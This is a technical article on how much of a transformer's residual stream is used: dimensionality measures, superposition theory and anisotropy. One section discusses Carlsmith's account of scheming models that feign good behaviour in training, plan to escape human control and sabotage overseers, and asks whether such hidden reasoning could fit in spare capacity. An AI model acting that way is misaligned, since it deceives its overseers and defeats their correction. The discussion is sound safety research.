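# Effective dimensionality of the residual stream in transformers

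## The residual stream and the ways to count its dimensions

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. The length of this list, the width *d*, is a design choice and is the same at every layer and for every input. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it is 4,096. The effective dimensionality of the residual stream is the number of these *d* dimensions that a trained model uses while it runs. Published estimates range from under 3% to about 90% of the width, and much of that spread comes from researchers measuring different things.

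### How the stream works

The model first looks up each token in a table, the embedding, to get a vector of *d* numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds up transformed copies of their vectors using those weights. The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, the neurons, applies a non-linear function to them, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get *d* numbers again.

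Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. In most current models each block takes a normalised copy, rescaled to a standard length, and adds its output to the original. With *x* for the vector at one position, a layer does this:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(\text{norm}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(x))$$

The attention block also uses the vectors at earlier positions. After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the model's prediction of the next token.

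At any depth, the stream is the embedding plus the sum of everything the blocks have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries information between layers. A block "reads" by projecting the stream onto some directions and "writes" by adding a vector to it. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel, each on only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces without interfering with each other. Whatever a block writes stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it.

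In the same paper, Elhage and colleagues called the stream's dimensions "bandwidth" and expected demand for it to be very high, because an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier blocks hold 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and they can affect the equally many neurons in the later blocks only through the stream. Elhage and colleagues also found some neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which hints that these neurons erase the information they have just read from the stream.

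Counting parts this way does not measure how full the stream is. Many neurons are inactive on any given token, and a vector can hold more features than it has dimensions if the features overlap slightly (superposition). The paper also reports an observation that suggests the stream is less crowded. In wide models, the embedding and unembedding mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest for the layers in between.

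Additivity also implies less than it first appears to. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that adding a vector at one layer also changes what every later block adds, because each block applies non-linear functions to a changed input. Normalisation alone is enough to cause this. Suppose a block writes a vector that is orthogonal to the stream's existing contents and equal to them in length. The total length grows by a factor of √2, so when the next block rescales its copy to the standard length, it receives the old contents at 71% of their former strength. A write into an entirely empty direction can therefore still disturb other computations.

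### Why spare room matters

Much of the safety interest in this subject comes from a worry about concurrent reasoning, a second computation that a model carries out in the same forward passes as its main task. A forward pass is one run through all the layers. A model that reasoned about a hidden goal while answering an ordinary question would need computation for the hidden reasoning and space to store its intermediate results. If both are scarce, the hidden reasoning makes the model a little worse at its visible task, and training might remove it.

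Joe Carlsmith discussed a version of this argument in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as a means of getting power later. A schemer must do extra reasoning to work out that good behaviour in training serves its goal, and to keep checking whether it is time to escape human control. If it also sabotages its overseers' work, it must avoid getting caught. Researchers on deceptive alignment call this extra computation a "speed cost". Carlsmith roughly estimated that in a network of 1,000 layers with fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input, a ten-step decision to play along would use about 0.1% of the computation available for the task. He compared this with a possible advantage of schemers, which is that their goals may be simpler and so need fewer parameters to represent. He estimated that this would save at most 0.0001% of the parameters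 in a trillion-parameter model.

He concluded that the speed penalty probably outweighs the saving, but he called the calculation hazy and thought both effects could be lost in the noise if training has "slack", meaning that it does not optimise hard enough to respond to such small differences. He also said it was unclear how the calculation applies to a model that does its extra reasoning in parallel with the task. Ten serial steps are a loss only if the task has to wait for them. Two computations that run in parallel lose no steps, but they share one vector per token, so how much the second one hurts performance depends on how much of the vector's width is free and how cleanly the layers can keep the contents apart.

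A later forum post, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, replies to Carlsmith and guesses that the extra computation scheming requires does not matter for systems like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before it answers. The post predicts that training would not remove a short passage of scheming at the start of the written reasoning. That may well be right, but it concerns reasoning in text, where a model can generate more tokens. The number of layers and the width are fixed inside a single forward pass, so there is a stronger case that the extra computation matters there.

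Whether the residual stream has free room is a separate question from whether using that room causes errors in the main task, and from whether training would penalize errors of that size. Measurements of activations address the first question and little else. To study the errors, researchers have to intervene on a model or give it two tasks at once, because the errors depend on what the later layers read as well as on what the stream contains. Whether training would penalize them depends on Carlsmith's slack, which no count of dimensions can determine. Concurrent reasoning could cause errors that training would penalize even if nine-tenths of the stream were empty, because the layers might read from the empty part too. In a crowded stream, the errors could still be too small for training to register.

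### Counting linear dimensions

Every linear measure of dimension starts from the variance spectrum, the list of variances of the data along its principal directions. To compute it, we take *n* residual-stream vectors from one layer, subtract their mean, and stack them as the rows of an *n* × *d* matrix. If the singular values of this matrix, in descending order, are σ₁, σ₂, …, then the variances are λᵢ = σᵢ²/*n*. Rotating the data leaves the spectrum unchanged. This is desirable because, as Elhage and colleagues observed, rotating the whole stream along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it doesn't change the model's behaviour.

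The measures differ in how they reduce the spectrum to one number. Two of them convert it to proportions, using either the variances, *p*ᵢ = λᵢ/Σλ, or the singular values, *q*ᵢ = σᵢ/Σσ, and then take the exponential of the entropy. If *K* directions share the variance equally and the others have none, the stable rank, the participation ratio and both entropy measures all equal *K*, and the 99% count is 99% of *K*, rounded up. On uneven spectra, the measures give different values, sometimes very different ones.

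If a residual stream of width 4,096 has variance 4,095 in one direction and variance 1 in each of the other 4,095, the first direction holds half of the total variance.

| Measure | Formula | Value | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | $\sum_i \lambda_i / \lambda_1$ | 2 | 0.05% |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$ | about 4 | 0.1% |
| Entropy rank on variances | $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$ | about 128 | 3% |
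| Effective rank (on singular values) | $\exp(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i)$ | about 3,900 | 95% |
| Components for 99% of variance | smallest $k$ with $\sum_{i \le k} \lambda_i \ge 0.99 \sum_i \lambda_i$ | 4,015 | 98% |

All five numbers are correct and describe the same cloud of points, but the stream appears to use almost none of its dimensions by participation ratio and almost all of them by effective rank.

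The stable rank is 2 because it divides the total variance by the largest variance and ignores how the rest is spread. The participation ratio squares the variances, so the strong direction contributes 4,095² to the denominator and the other 4,095 directions together contribute only 4,095. The entropy on variances weights each direction by its share of the total, which gives the many weak directions more influence. The entropy on singular values uses the square roots of the variances, which reduces the strong direction from 4,095 times the size of each other direction to about 64 times. With 4,095 other directions, this has little effect on the result. If the strong direction is removed, all four measures rise to 4,095. The entropy on singular values rises only slightly, while the participation ratio increases about a thousandfold.

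Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, shows that three of these measures are exponentials of the Rényi entropy, a generalised entropy with an adjustable order. The entropy rank on variances has order one, the participation ratio order two, and the ratio of total to largest variance order infinity. Higher orders give more weight to the largest variances, so the participation ratio can never exceed the entropy rank on variances. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives the same bound from Jensen's inequality. The gap also appears, in milder form, in ordinary data. For 30 personality scores from 617,180 respondents, Del Giudice obtained 17.5, 10.8 and 4.4 at the three orders. He recommends the entropy version for general use and the participation ratio as a reasonable lower bound, and he considers the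 third measure too insensitive for most purposes.

The names can also mislead, because "effective rank" can refer to two different quantities. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) defines the measure on the singular values of any matrix. In the worked example, it is 3,900 when computed on a matrix of activations, as *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) does, and 128 when computed on the covariance matrix, whose singular values are the variances. Both uses fit the definition. Roy and Vetterli also interpret the measure as the average number of significant coefficients needed to describe a random vector. Their derivation takes the proportions from variances, so for activations this interpretation applies to the 128. The larger figure is still a valid summary of how even the spectrum is, but it is not a count of coefficients.

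Stable rank has the same ambiguity. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) gives the usual definition, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Applied to activations, this is the formula in the table. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026), a study of vision transformers, computes stable rank on the covariance matrix instead, so the variances themselves are squared. In the worked example, this version gives 1.0002.

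The choice of variance threshold is also subjective. Common rules retain 80%, 90% or 99% of the variance, and in the example 80% takes 2,458 components while 99% takes 4,015. The result also depends on whether the mean is subtracted first. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how varied language models' answers are, computed its ranks on centred data and found smaller values without centring, because a large shared mean acts like one more very strong direction.

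These choices matter in practice. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small models of width 768 and found a participation ratio of roughly ten in the middle layers, a little over 1% of the width. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports an effective rank of 2,351 for the attention output at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, or 57% of the width. The two figures do not isolate the effect of the formula, because they come from different models and different places in the network, but the worked example shows that the choice of formula alone can produce a gap that large.

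### Linear and intrinsic dimension

All the measures so far count straight directions. When data lie on a curve or a bent surface, the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point, called the intrinsic dimension, may be far smaller than the number of straight directions the shape spans. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) uses a ring as an example. One angle locates any point on the ring, so its intrinsic dimension is one. A flat ring spans two linear dimensions, and a twisted one spans three or more.

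Language models contain such curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are in the current line. For each count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the residual stream after an early layer over all tokens with that count. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve. Its intrinsic dimension is one because the count is a single number, but the curve bends through several linear dimensions, and six principal components capture 95% of the variance among the averages.

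The rippled curve is a compromise between two other ways of representing the count. Giving each of the 150 counts its own direction, at right angles to the rest, would take up a great deal of the model's width for a minor variable, while placing them all along one straight line would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

Gurnee and colleagues then checked that the model uses this subspace. Erasing it did considerable damage only where the next token was a line break. Replacing only the activity in its six dimensions with the average for a different character count changed where the model broke the line. They caution that directions carrying one variable may also carry others in superposition, so finding a subspace does not show that it is reserved for one variable. This caution applies to any estimate of free room, though they thought sharing less likely here because the character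 count is active on almost every token.

The six linear dimensions are more relevant to the question of room, because a second computation would have to avoid all six to keep from interfering with the character count. The intrinsic dimension is the number of quantities by which the data vary, and it is not always the smaller figure. If the 4,096-dimensional cloud in the worked example is Gaussian, it has some thickness in every direction, so its intrinsic dimension is 4,096, while its participation ratio is 4. Intrinsic and linear measures can also move in opposite directions within one model. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) found that intrinsic dimension, estimated from the distances between neighbouring points, fell with depth in five of seven models while the effective rank of the whole cloud rose.

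### Which activations to sample

Researchers compute a spectrum from a set of vectors, which they collect in at least three ways. Some use all the tokens in a single prompt. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) does this because tokens in the same prompt interact through attention. Others use only the last token of each of many prompts. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) uses that position because the model's answer to a question comes from it. Still others pool tokens from a whole corpus.

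These are different clouds, and a figure for one does not determine the figure for another. Suppose the tokens in each of 1,000 prompts vary along a single direction, orthogonal to the directions for all the other prompts. Each prompt alone then has a participation ratio of 1, but if the prompts vary equally and have the same mean, the pooled cloud has a ratio of 1,000. The reverse is also possible, since tokens within each prompt may spread across many directions while the last tokens of all the prompts lie close to one line. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* keeps separate ratios for the spread within groups, between groups and in the pool, and notes that the first two do not in general add up to the third.

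A high pooled dimension can still leave plenty of space for concurrent reasoning on any one token. If a corpus contains cookery, tax law and Python, the pooled activations include the directions for all three, but no single token needs them all at once. The measured dimension also depends on the choice of prompts. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), the participation ratio in one subspace tied to next-token prediction was about 4 on one set of prompts and about 14 on another.

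Studies also differ in how they average. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) decomposed the tokens of each 32,000-token prompt separately, averaged the spectra over prompts and training runs, and computed one effective rank from the average. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* computed an effective rank for each batch of tokens and averaged the ranks. These two procedures can give different results on the same data. Studies also measure at different points. The long-context study measured before the attention block, after adding its output, and after adding the MLP output, while other studies measure a block's output before it is added to the stream.

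Sample size limits all of these measures. After the mean is subtracted, a 500-token prompt can show at most 499 dimensions, however wide the model is. Even much larger samples give biased estimates, because a finite sample exaggerates the large variances and understates the small ones. Del Giudice warns that this generally makes the estimates too low. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) notes that researchers typically compute the participation ratio from the covariance of a finite sample. For Gaussian data with equal variance in all *d* directions, a sample of *n* vectors gives a participation ratio close to *nd*/(*n* + *d*). If the true dimension is 4,096, a sample of 4,096 vectors gives about 2,048, and ten times as many vectors give only about 3,700.

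## Theory: how much a vector of fixed width can carry

A vector of width *d* has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more if they can overlap slightly, which makes superposition possible. Most theory about how neural networks store information starts from this fact. In that theory, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French", and each feature has its own direction. The residual stream at one position is then the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

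### How many directions fit

Two random unit vectors in *d* dimensions have a cosine that averages zero and is typically about 1/√*d* in size. At a width of 4,096 that is 1/64, or 0.016. Much larger cosines are very rare: the chance that a random pair exceeds ε in either direction is at most 2exp(−*d*ε²/2). A set of *N* vectors has about *N*²/2 pairs, and adding up this chance over all of them shows that a set with no overlap above ε must exist whenever

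$$N \le \exp(d\varepsilon^2/4)$$

At width 4,096, limiting the overlap (cosine) between any two directions to 0.1 allows at least 28,000 directions, and a limit of 0.2 allows at least 6 × 10¹⁷. The count grows exponentially with the width, but it depends so heavily on the limit that no single count is very reliable. The Welch bound implies that the average squared cosine among *N* directions cannot fall below about 1/*d* when *N* is much larger than the width *d*. Random directions already achieve this, so choosing them more carefully cannot reduce the average by much.

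Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tried to measure how much overlap real models tolerate. For dozens of open models, he computed the cosines between all pairs of token embeddings and took the mean plus two standard deviations as the limit. This limit was below 0.1 for many wider models and above 0.2 for another group, most of which share one matrix between embedding and unembedding. The low values fit the theory, but they are weak evidence about capacity because random vectors of width 4,096 would give 0.031 whether there were ten thousand or ten billion of them. Guha also found lower limits in larger models, but random vectors would show the same trend as width increased. He treats the claim that these results extend from embeddings to features inside the model as a hypothesis.

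### Why rarely active features can share dimensions

Fitting many directions into a vector helps little unless a layer can read the features back. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to find out when it helps for features to share dimensions. Each network compressed a list of feature values into a shorter vector, *h* = *Wx*, and then tried to rebuild the list as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and some features counted more than others in the training loss.

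When every feature was active all the time, a network with five dimensions kept only the five most important of 20 features. As the features became sparser, meaning more often zero, the network began to store extra ones by letting some overlap, beginning with the less important. At first it placed them in opposite pairs, and later in more complicated shapes. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

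*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a two-feature example that explains both results. Suppose two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. ReLU(*h*) recovers the first and ReLU(−*h*) the second, except when both are active and cancel. If each is active independently with probability *p*, the expected squared error is 2*p*². Storing one feature perfectly and always reading the other as zero gives an error of *p*, so at *p* = 0.01 sharing has one-fiftieth of the error. A linear readout of the shared number leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, no matter how rare the features are.

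Two features that point in opposite directions get half a dimension each, and five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane get two-fifths each. These fractions can never add up to more than the stream's width, *d*. A stream whose dimensions are all allocated can therefore still represent more features if every feature gets a smaller fraction.

### The cost of using many features at once

Suppose *s* features are active at unit strength in random directions, and a layer reads one of them by projecting the stream onto that feature's direction. It gets the correct value, 1, plus the sum of *s* − 1 cosines with the other active directions. Each cosine has mean zero and variance 1/*d*, and they are independent, so the variances add:

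$$\text{readout noise} \approx \sqrt{\frac{s-1}{d}}$$

This noise, called interference, depends on how many features are active together, not on how many the model represents in total. At width 4,096, the noise is 0.156 with 101 active features and 0.221 with 201. Doubling the number of active features therefore raises the noise by about 41%, so it grows gradually and there is no sharp limit on how many features the vector can hold.

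False readings can increase more sharply than the noise. If the layer treats any reading above 0.5 as active, noise will sometimes make an inactive feature register as active. The table shows the number of these errors for a model with 100,000 inactive features, assuming the noise is Gaussian.

| Active features | Readout noise at *d* = 4,096 | False readings among 100,000 inactive features |
|---|---|---|
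| 51 | 0.110 | fewer than 1 |
| 101 | 0.156 | about 70 |
| 201 | 0.221 | about 1,200 |
| 401 | 0.313 | about 5,500 |

Increasing the number of active features from 101 to 201 multiplies the false readings by about 17. A layer can raise its threshold to suppress them, but then it misses or weakens more real signals.

The formula roughly estimates how much a second computation in the same forward pass would interfere with the main task. If the main task has 100 interfering features and the second computation adds ten of equal strength, the standard deviation of the noise rises by about 5%. If it adds 100, the main task's features become as hard to read as they would be in a stream of half the width. Each feature contributes its squared strength to the variance, so a second computation at half strength adds only a quarter as much variance to the main task's noise, but its own weaker features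 are subject to the main task's full noise. Amplifying the whole stream does not help because, as *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out, that magnifies the signal and the interference by the same factor.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, put the same noise formula into the toy model and derived how training responds. They found a critical width, proportional to *s* log(*N*/*s*) for *N* features with *s* active on average. Above this width, the network represents every feature, and the total error is inversely proportional to width. The error also grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, because doubling that number doubles both how many features are affected and the squared noise in each. Below the critical width, the network leaves out some features entirely, even when all are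 equally common and equally important. Networks trained on 10,000 features with 50 active at a time behaved as predicted. If the unknown constant of proportionality is set to one, a network with a width of 4,096 and a million features would reach the threshold at about 550 active features. Crowding in such a network would appear partly as missing features, which measuring the noise in the remaining ones would not detect.

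Estimates of features per dimension come from rearranging the same relation. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) assumes that *N* features, each active with probability *p*, must satisfy *Np* ln(1/*p*) ≤ *d*. Since *Np* is the number of features active at once, *s*, this is equivalent to *s* ln(*N*/*s*) ≤ *d*. For the small language model Pythia-410M, with features active about 0.8% of the time, the paper estimates about 27 features per dimension. This estimate depends on the accuracy of the 0.8% figure. The formula also fails for features that are nearly always active, because the limit on *N* grows without bound as *p* approaches 1.

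### Average and worst cases

The noise formula describes typical combinations of features. If 100 overlaps of 1/64 all had the same sign, they would add up to 1.56, which is larger than the signal. A guarantee for every possible combination therefore needs much more width. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout with such a guarantee needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features consistent with the vector needs a width proportional to *s* log(*N*/*s*). The critical width of Guo and colleagues has the same form, but they used a much simpler decoder and required only low average error.

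Transformer layers do not run a search of that kind when they read the stream, so capacity is limited more by what the layers can read than by what the vector can store. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each contains 65,536 bits, and specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes only about 1,470 bits. In principle the vector could record the active set more than 40 times over, but the layers cannot decode information packed that densely.

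### Storing features and computing with them

So far, the network has only had to reproduce its input. A language model has to combine features into new ones, and its capacity is far smaller when it does.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied how a network can compute the logical AND of every pair of on-or-off features when at most a fixed small number are on at once. Their network connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, and the neuron fires when at least two of them are on. Averaging all the neurons connected to both feature A and feature B shows whether both are on. Some of those neurons also fire because of other features, but this is rare when few features are on, so the average is nearly right. For *N* features that are themselves in superposition, about √*N* neurons are enough, up to logarithmic factors,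 to compute all of the roughly *N*²/2 outputs, whereas the obvious method uses one neuron per pair.

They then stacked such layers, with extra layers in between to clean up the errors, and concluded that a network of width *d* can imitate a logical circuit of width about *d*^1.5, or 262,000 when *d* is 4,096. But the required width also grows with the square of *s*, the number of features on at once. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the imitated circuit has width *d*^1.5/*s*³, so at *d* = 4,096 the advantage over using one neuron per gate is gone once more than four features are on. This limit applies to one construction, and a better one may exist. The ignored factors can also be large. For the version with unmixed inputs, Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic factor alone reaches 2.5 × 10¹⁰ at a million features.

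Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on how many pairwise ANDs a network can compute, whatever its construction. If one network design can compute any chosen list of *M* pairwise ANDs, different lists need different parameter settings, so the parameters must hold on the order of *M* log *M* bits to distinguish all the lists. A layer of *n* neurons has about *n*² weights. If each weight carries a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, *M* can be at most on the order of *n*²/log *n*. This limit does not apply to features that are only represented, whose number can grow exponentially with *n*.

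Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to the limit, makes no errors and can be chained to any depth. It assumes that about two input features are on at once. For *v* features, the resources required grow by a factor of about *v*2^*v*, which is about 10,000 at *v* = 10. The lower bound assumes nothing about architecture, but it applies to a design that must handle every list. A particular list with a convenient structure could require much less, and the tasks in human language have plenty of structure.

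### Many small networks inside a large one

Concurrent reasoning would need several steps in sequence, which is more than a collection of AND gates. The closest theoretical model is a construction that packs many small neural networks, or circuits, into one large network. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a first version as *Circuits in Superposition*. In that version, the large network needs about as many parameters as all the small ones combined, multiplied by the number active at once. The paper miscalculated how errors build up over several layers, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* replaced its construction with one whose errors stay under control.

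The corrected version places *T* circuits, each with *c* neurons per layer, in a plain multilayer network of width *d*. Only *z* circuits are active in any one forward pass. The construction copies each small neuron onto several large ones, such that small neurons from two different circuits never have more than one large neuron in common, and reads a value by averaging the copies. The main error takes two steps. Active circuits first leak a little signal into idle circuits that share neurons with them. At the next layer, the idle circuits' weights, which are still in the matrix, process this leaked signal and pass it back to the active circuits as noise. The typical size of the error is

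$$\sqrt{\frac{z\,T\,c^2}{d^2}}$$

and it grows with the square root of depth. Going from one active circuit to two raises it by 41%, just as doubling the load does for stored features. Unlike the noise in storage, though, it also grows with *T*, the number of circuits the network knows. Requiring every circuit to work on every input gives a maximum, up to logarithmic factors, of

$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{d^2}{z^2 c^2}$$

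With *d* = 4,096 and *c* = 16, this allows 65,536 circuits if one is active at a time, 16,384 if two are, and 655 if ten are. Separate blocks of neurons would hold 256 circuits without interference, and all 256 could run at once. Superposition therefore holds more circuits than separate blocks only when *z*, the number active at once, is below √(*d*/*c*), here 16.

These formulas assume that the circuits have unrelated weights and that small amounts of noise don't affect an idle circuit. *Rotations in Superposition* tested the idea, with some adjustments, by setting a network's weights by hand. The network had width 1,000 and contained 557 circuits of four neurons each, about twice as many as separate blocks would allow. Each circuit repeatedly rotated a two-dimensional vector if a switch was on. On average, the circuits did better than a trivial guess for the first three of five rotations,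 or the first four if only one circuit was active. With three circuits active, however, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation for some inputs.

The failures followed a pattern that the formula does not capture. When the noise became strong enough to activate neurons belonging to idle circuits, those neurons passed on more noise, which activated still more of them. The paper calls this a "seizure". Errors mostly matched the predictions before it and grew much faster afterward. Interference in a stored vector rises smoothly, but a computation that depends on idle circuits staying inactive can have a tipping point. The test did not include active error correction, which the paper suggests could keep the circuits stable for many more layers.

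In the discussion under the post, one author says the framework works while *T*(*c*/*d*)² is below 0.004. At the size they tested, that allows 250 circuits, exactly the number that fits without superposition. If the same threshold held at width 4,096, superposition would fit about four times as many four-neuron circuits as separate blocks would. The theoretical maximum with one active circuit would be about a thousand times as many as with separate blocks. The authors doubt that current models come near this limit and suspect that they instead reuse fewer, more general circuits, such as one that serves every fact whose answer is "Paris".

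### Does interference limit real models?

If overlapping features cause errors, wider models should make fewer errors. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used this to explain why language models improve predictably with size. They trained a version of the toy model with an adjustable amount of superposition. With little superposition, the loss came from the features the network left out, so how it fell with width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the loss came from squared overlaps, which average about 1/*d*, so it fell in inverse proportion to width for a wide range of feature frequencies.

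In four families of open language models, the part of the loss that depends on width fell roughly as *d*^−0.91, close to the predicted *d*^−1. If overlap between features explains this, width still constrains current models, since each doubling removes nearly half of that loss. That would count against the idea that the stream is mostly unused. But the comparison treats each vocabulary token as a feature and examines only the output matrix. As Shi and colleagues note, it does not measure the intermediate layers, where a second computation would have to run. Wider models also tend to have more layers and parameters, so a matching exponent does not establish that overlap is the cause.

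### From random features to trained ones

The formulas assume that features have random directions and occur independently, but neither assumption holds for language. A text about football is likely to mention teams, scores and players, and unlikely to mention enzymes. Training can give features that rarely occur together opposite or overlapping directions with little interference in practice. Features that often occur together can get well-separated directions, or aligned ones that reinforce each other. A trained stream may therefore have less harmful interference on ordinary text than the formulas predict.

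The advantage depends on which combinations of features occurred in training. Three directions in a plane are farthest apart at 120°, and a ReLU readout can then recover any one feature perfectly when it is active alone. But if all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from none being active. A second computation on an unrelated subject would create combinations that ordinary text does not, so its interference could be worse than the random estimate until training adjusted the directions. If the second computation ran often during training, the model could learn to separate it from the first, but this would use up some of the slack.

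It is also uncertain whether gradient descent finds anything like these constructions, because they prove only that suitable weights exist. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that appeared to compute 100 non-linear functions, since it had a lower loss than one that computed 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. Later experiments traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the task, and it vanished when the researchers removed the mixing. When trained on the clean task with the usual squared error, the network computed half the functions and ignored the others. When trained with a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily, it shared neurons between functions, using five to seven for each. Adler and Shavit also report that later work found one of their techniques in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. Trained networks can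 therefore compute in superposition, but whether they do depends strongly on the loss function.

Counting the features in a large model is also hard. Researchers at Anthropic extracted about twelve million interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the full number could be orders of magnitude higher. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that such networks score nearly as well on several standard tests when their directions barely move from random starting values. Extracting many interpretable features is therefore good evidence that the residual stream carries many kinds of information, but the number extracted is not a reliable count of them.

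### Why variance does not count features

Effective rank and participation ratio measure how variance is spread across directions, which under superposition does not show how many features there are. If a stream of width 4,096 contains *N* equally common, equally strong features in random directions, its variance is spread almost evenly, so the participation ratio is close to 4,096 whether *N* is a hundred thousand or a hundred million. If one strong feature is then added with as much variance as all the others together, the participation ratio drops to about 4, as in the worked example of the previous section, although every other feature is still there. Layers that read at right angles to the strong feature can read the rest as well as before.

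The noise formula also shows how much room can remain on any one token when the pooled dimension is high. Suppose 4,096 features each have their own perpendicular direction, and each is active on 0.1% of tokens. All the measures would indicate full use of the width, but only about four features would be active on a typical token, so a second computation using random directions would have readout noise of only about 0.03 from them.

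Low dimension does limit a model if its activations lie entirely within a small subspace. If they were confined to a tenth of the width, 101 active features would have a readout noise of 0.49 instead of 0.156, and the other nine-tenths would be free for another computation. A spectrum with 99% of its variance in a tenth of the directions does not show that the other directions are free. The remaining 1% of the variance may hold thousands of weak features that later layers amplify and use, and a second computation placed there would interfere with them.

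## Anisotropy, rogue dimensions and massive activations

A simple test of whether a model spreads its activations over its whole width is to average the cosine between the activations of random pairs of tokens. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so activations spread evenly over all directions have an average of zero. An average well above zero is a sign of anisotropy, an uneven spread over directions. Transformers often have very high averages, but researchers have traced much of the effect to a few coordinates and, in newer models, to a few tokens. A high average therefore does not by itself show that a model leaves most of its width unused, as early results suggested.

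### From a narrow cone to a few coordinates

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, applied this test to ELMo, a recurrent network, and to two early transformers: BERT, which fills in masked words using the text on both sides, and GPT-2, which predicts the next token. Ethayarajh fed them sentences from standard similarity tests and, at each layer, averaged the cosines between the vectors of 1,000 randomly sampled words. Every layer above the input was anisotropic in all three models. In GPT-2, the average cosine was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose to almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone, and later papers adopted this view.

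The cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so it is possible to check where a high value comes from:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine similarity between two token representations, averaged over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They did this for every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all of width 768. In the most anisotropic layers, one to three coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions, contributed nearly all of the average cosine similarity.

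| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three | Variation in cosine still explained without those three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 15% |

The last column comes from a second test. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top three coordinates, recomputed the cosines, and checked how well the new values predicted the old ones. In BERT's layer 11, the new values accounted for only 5% of the variation in the old ones, so a ranking of token pairs by similarity reflected little besides the rogue dimension.

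A small example shows how one coordinate can do this. Suppose each token's vector has 768 coordinates, one of which is always 20, while the other 767 are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product of two such vectors averages 20² = 400, and their squared length is about 400 + 767, so the average cosine is about

$$\frac{400}{400 + 767} \approx 0.34$$

The vectors appear to lie in a cone, but 767 of the 768 coordinates vary evenly and independently. The participation ratio is 767 after subtracting the mean and about 8.5 before.

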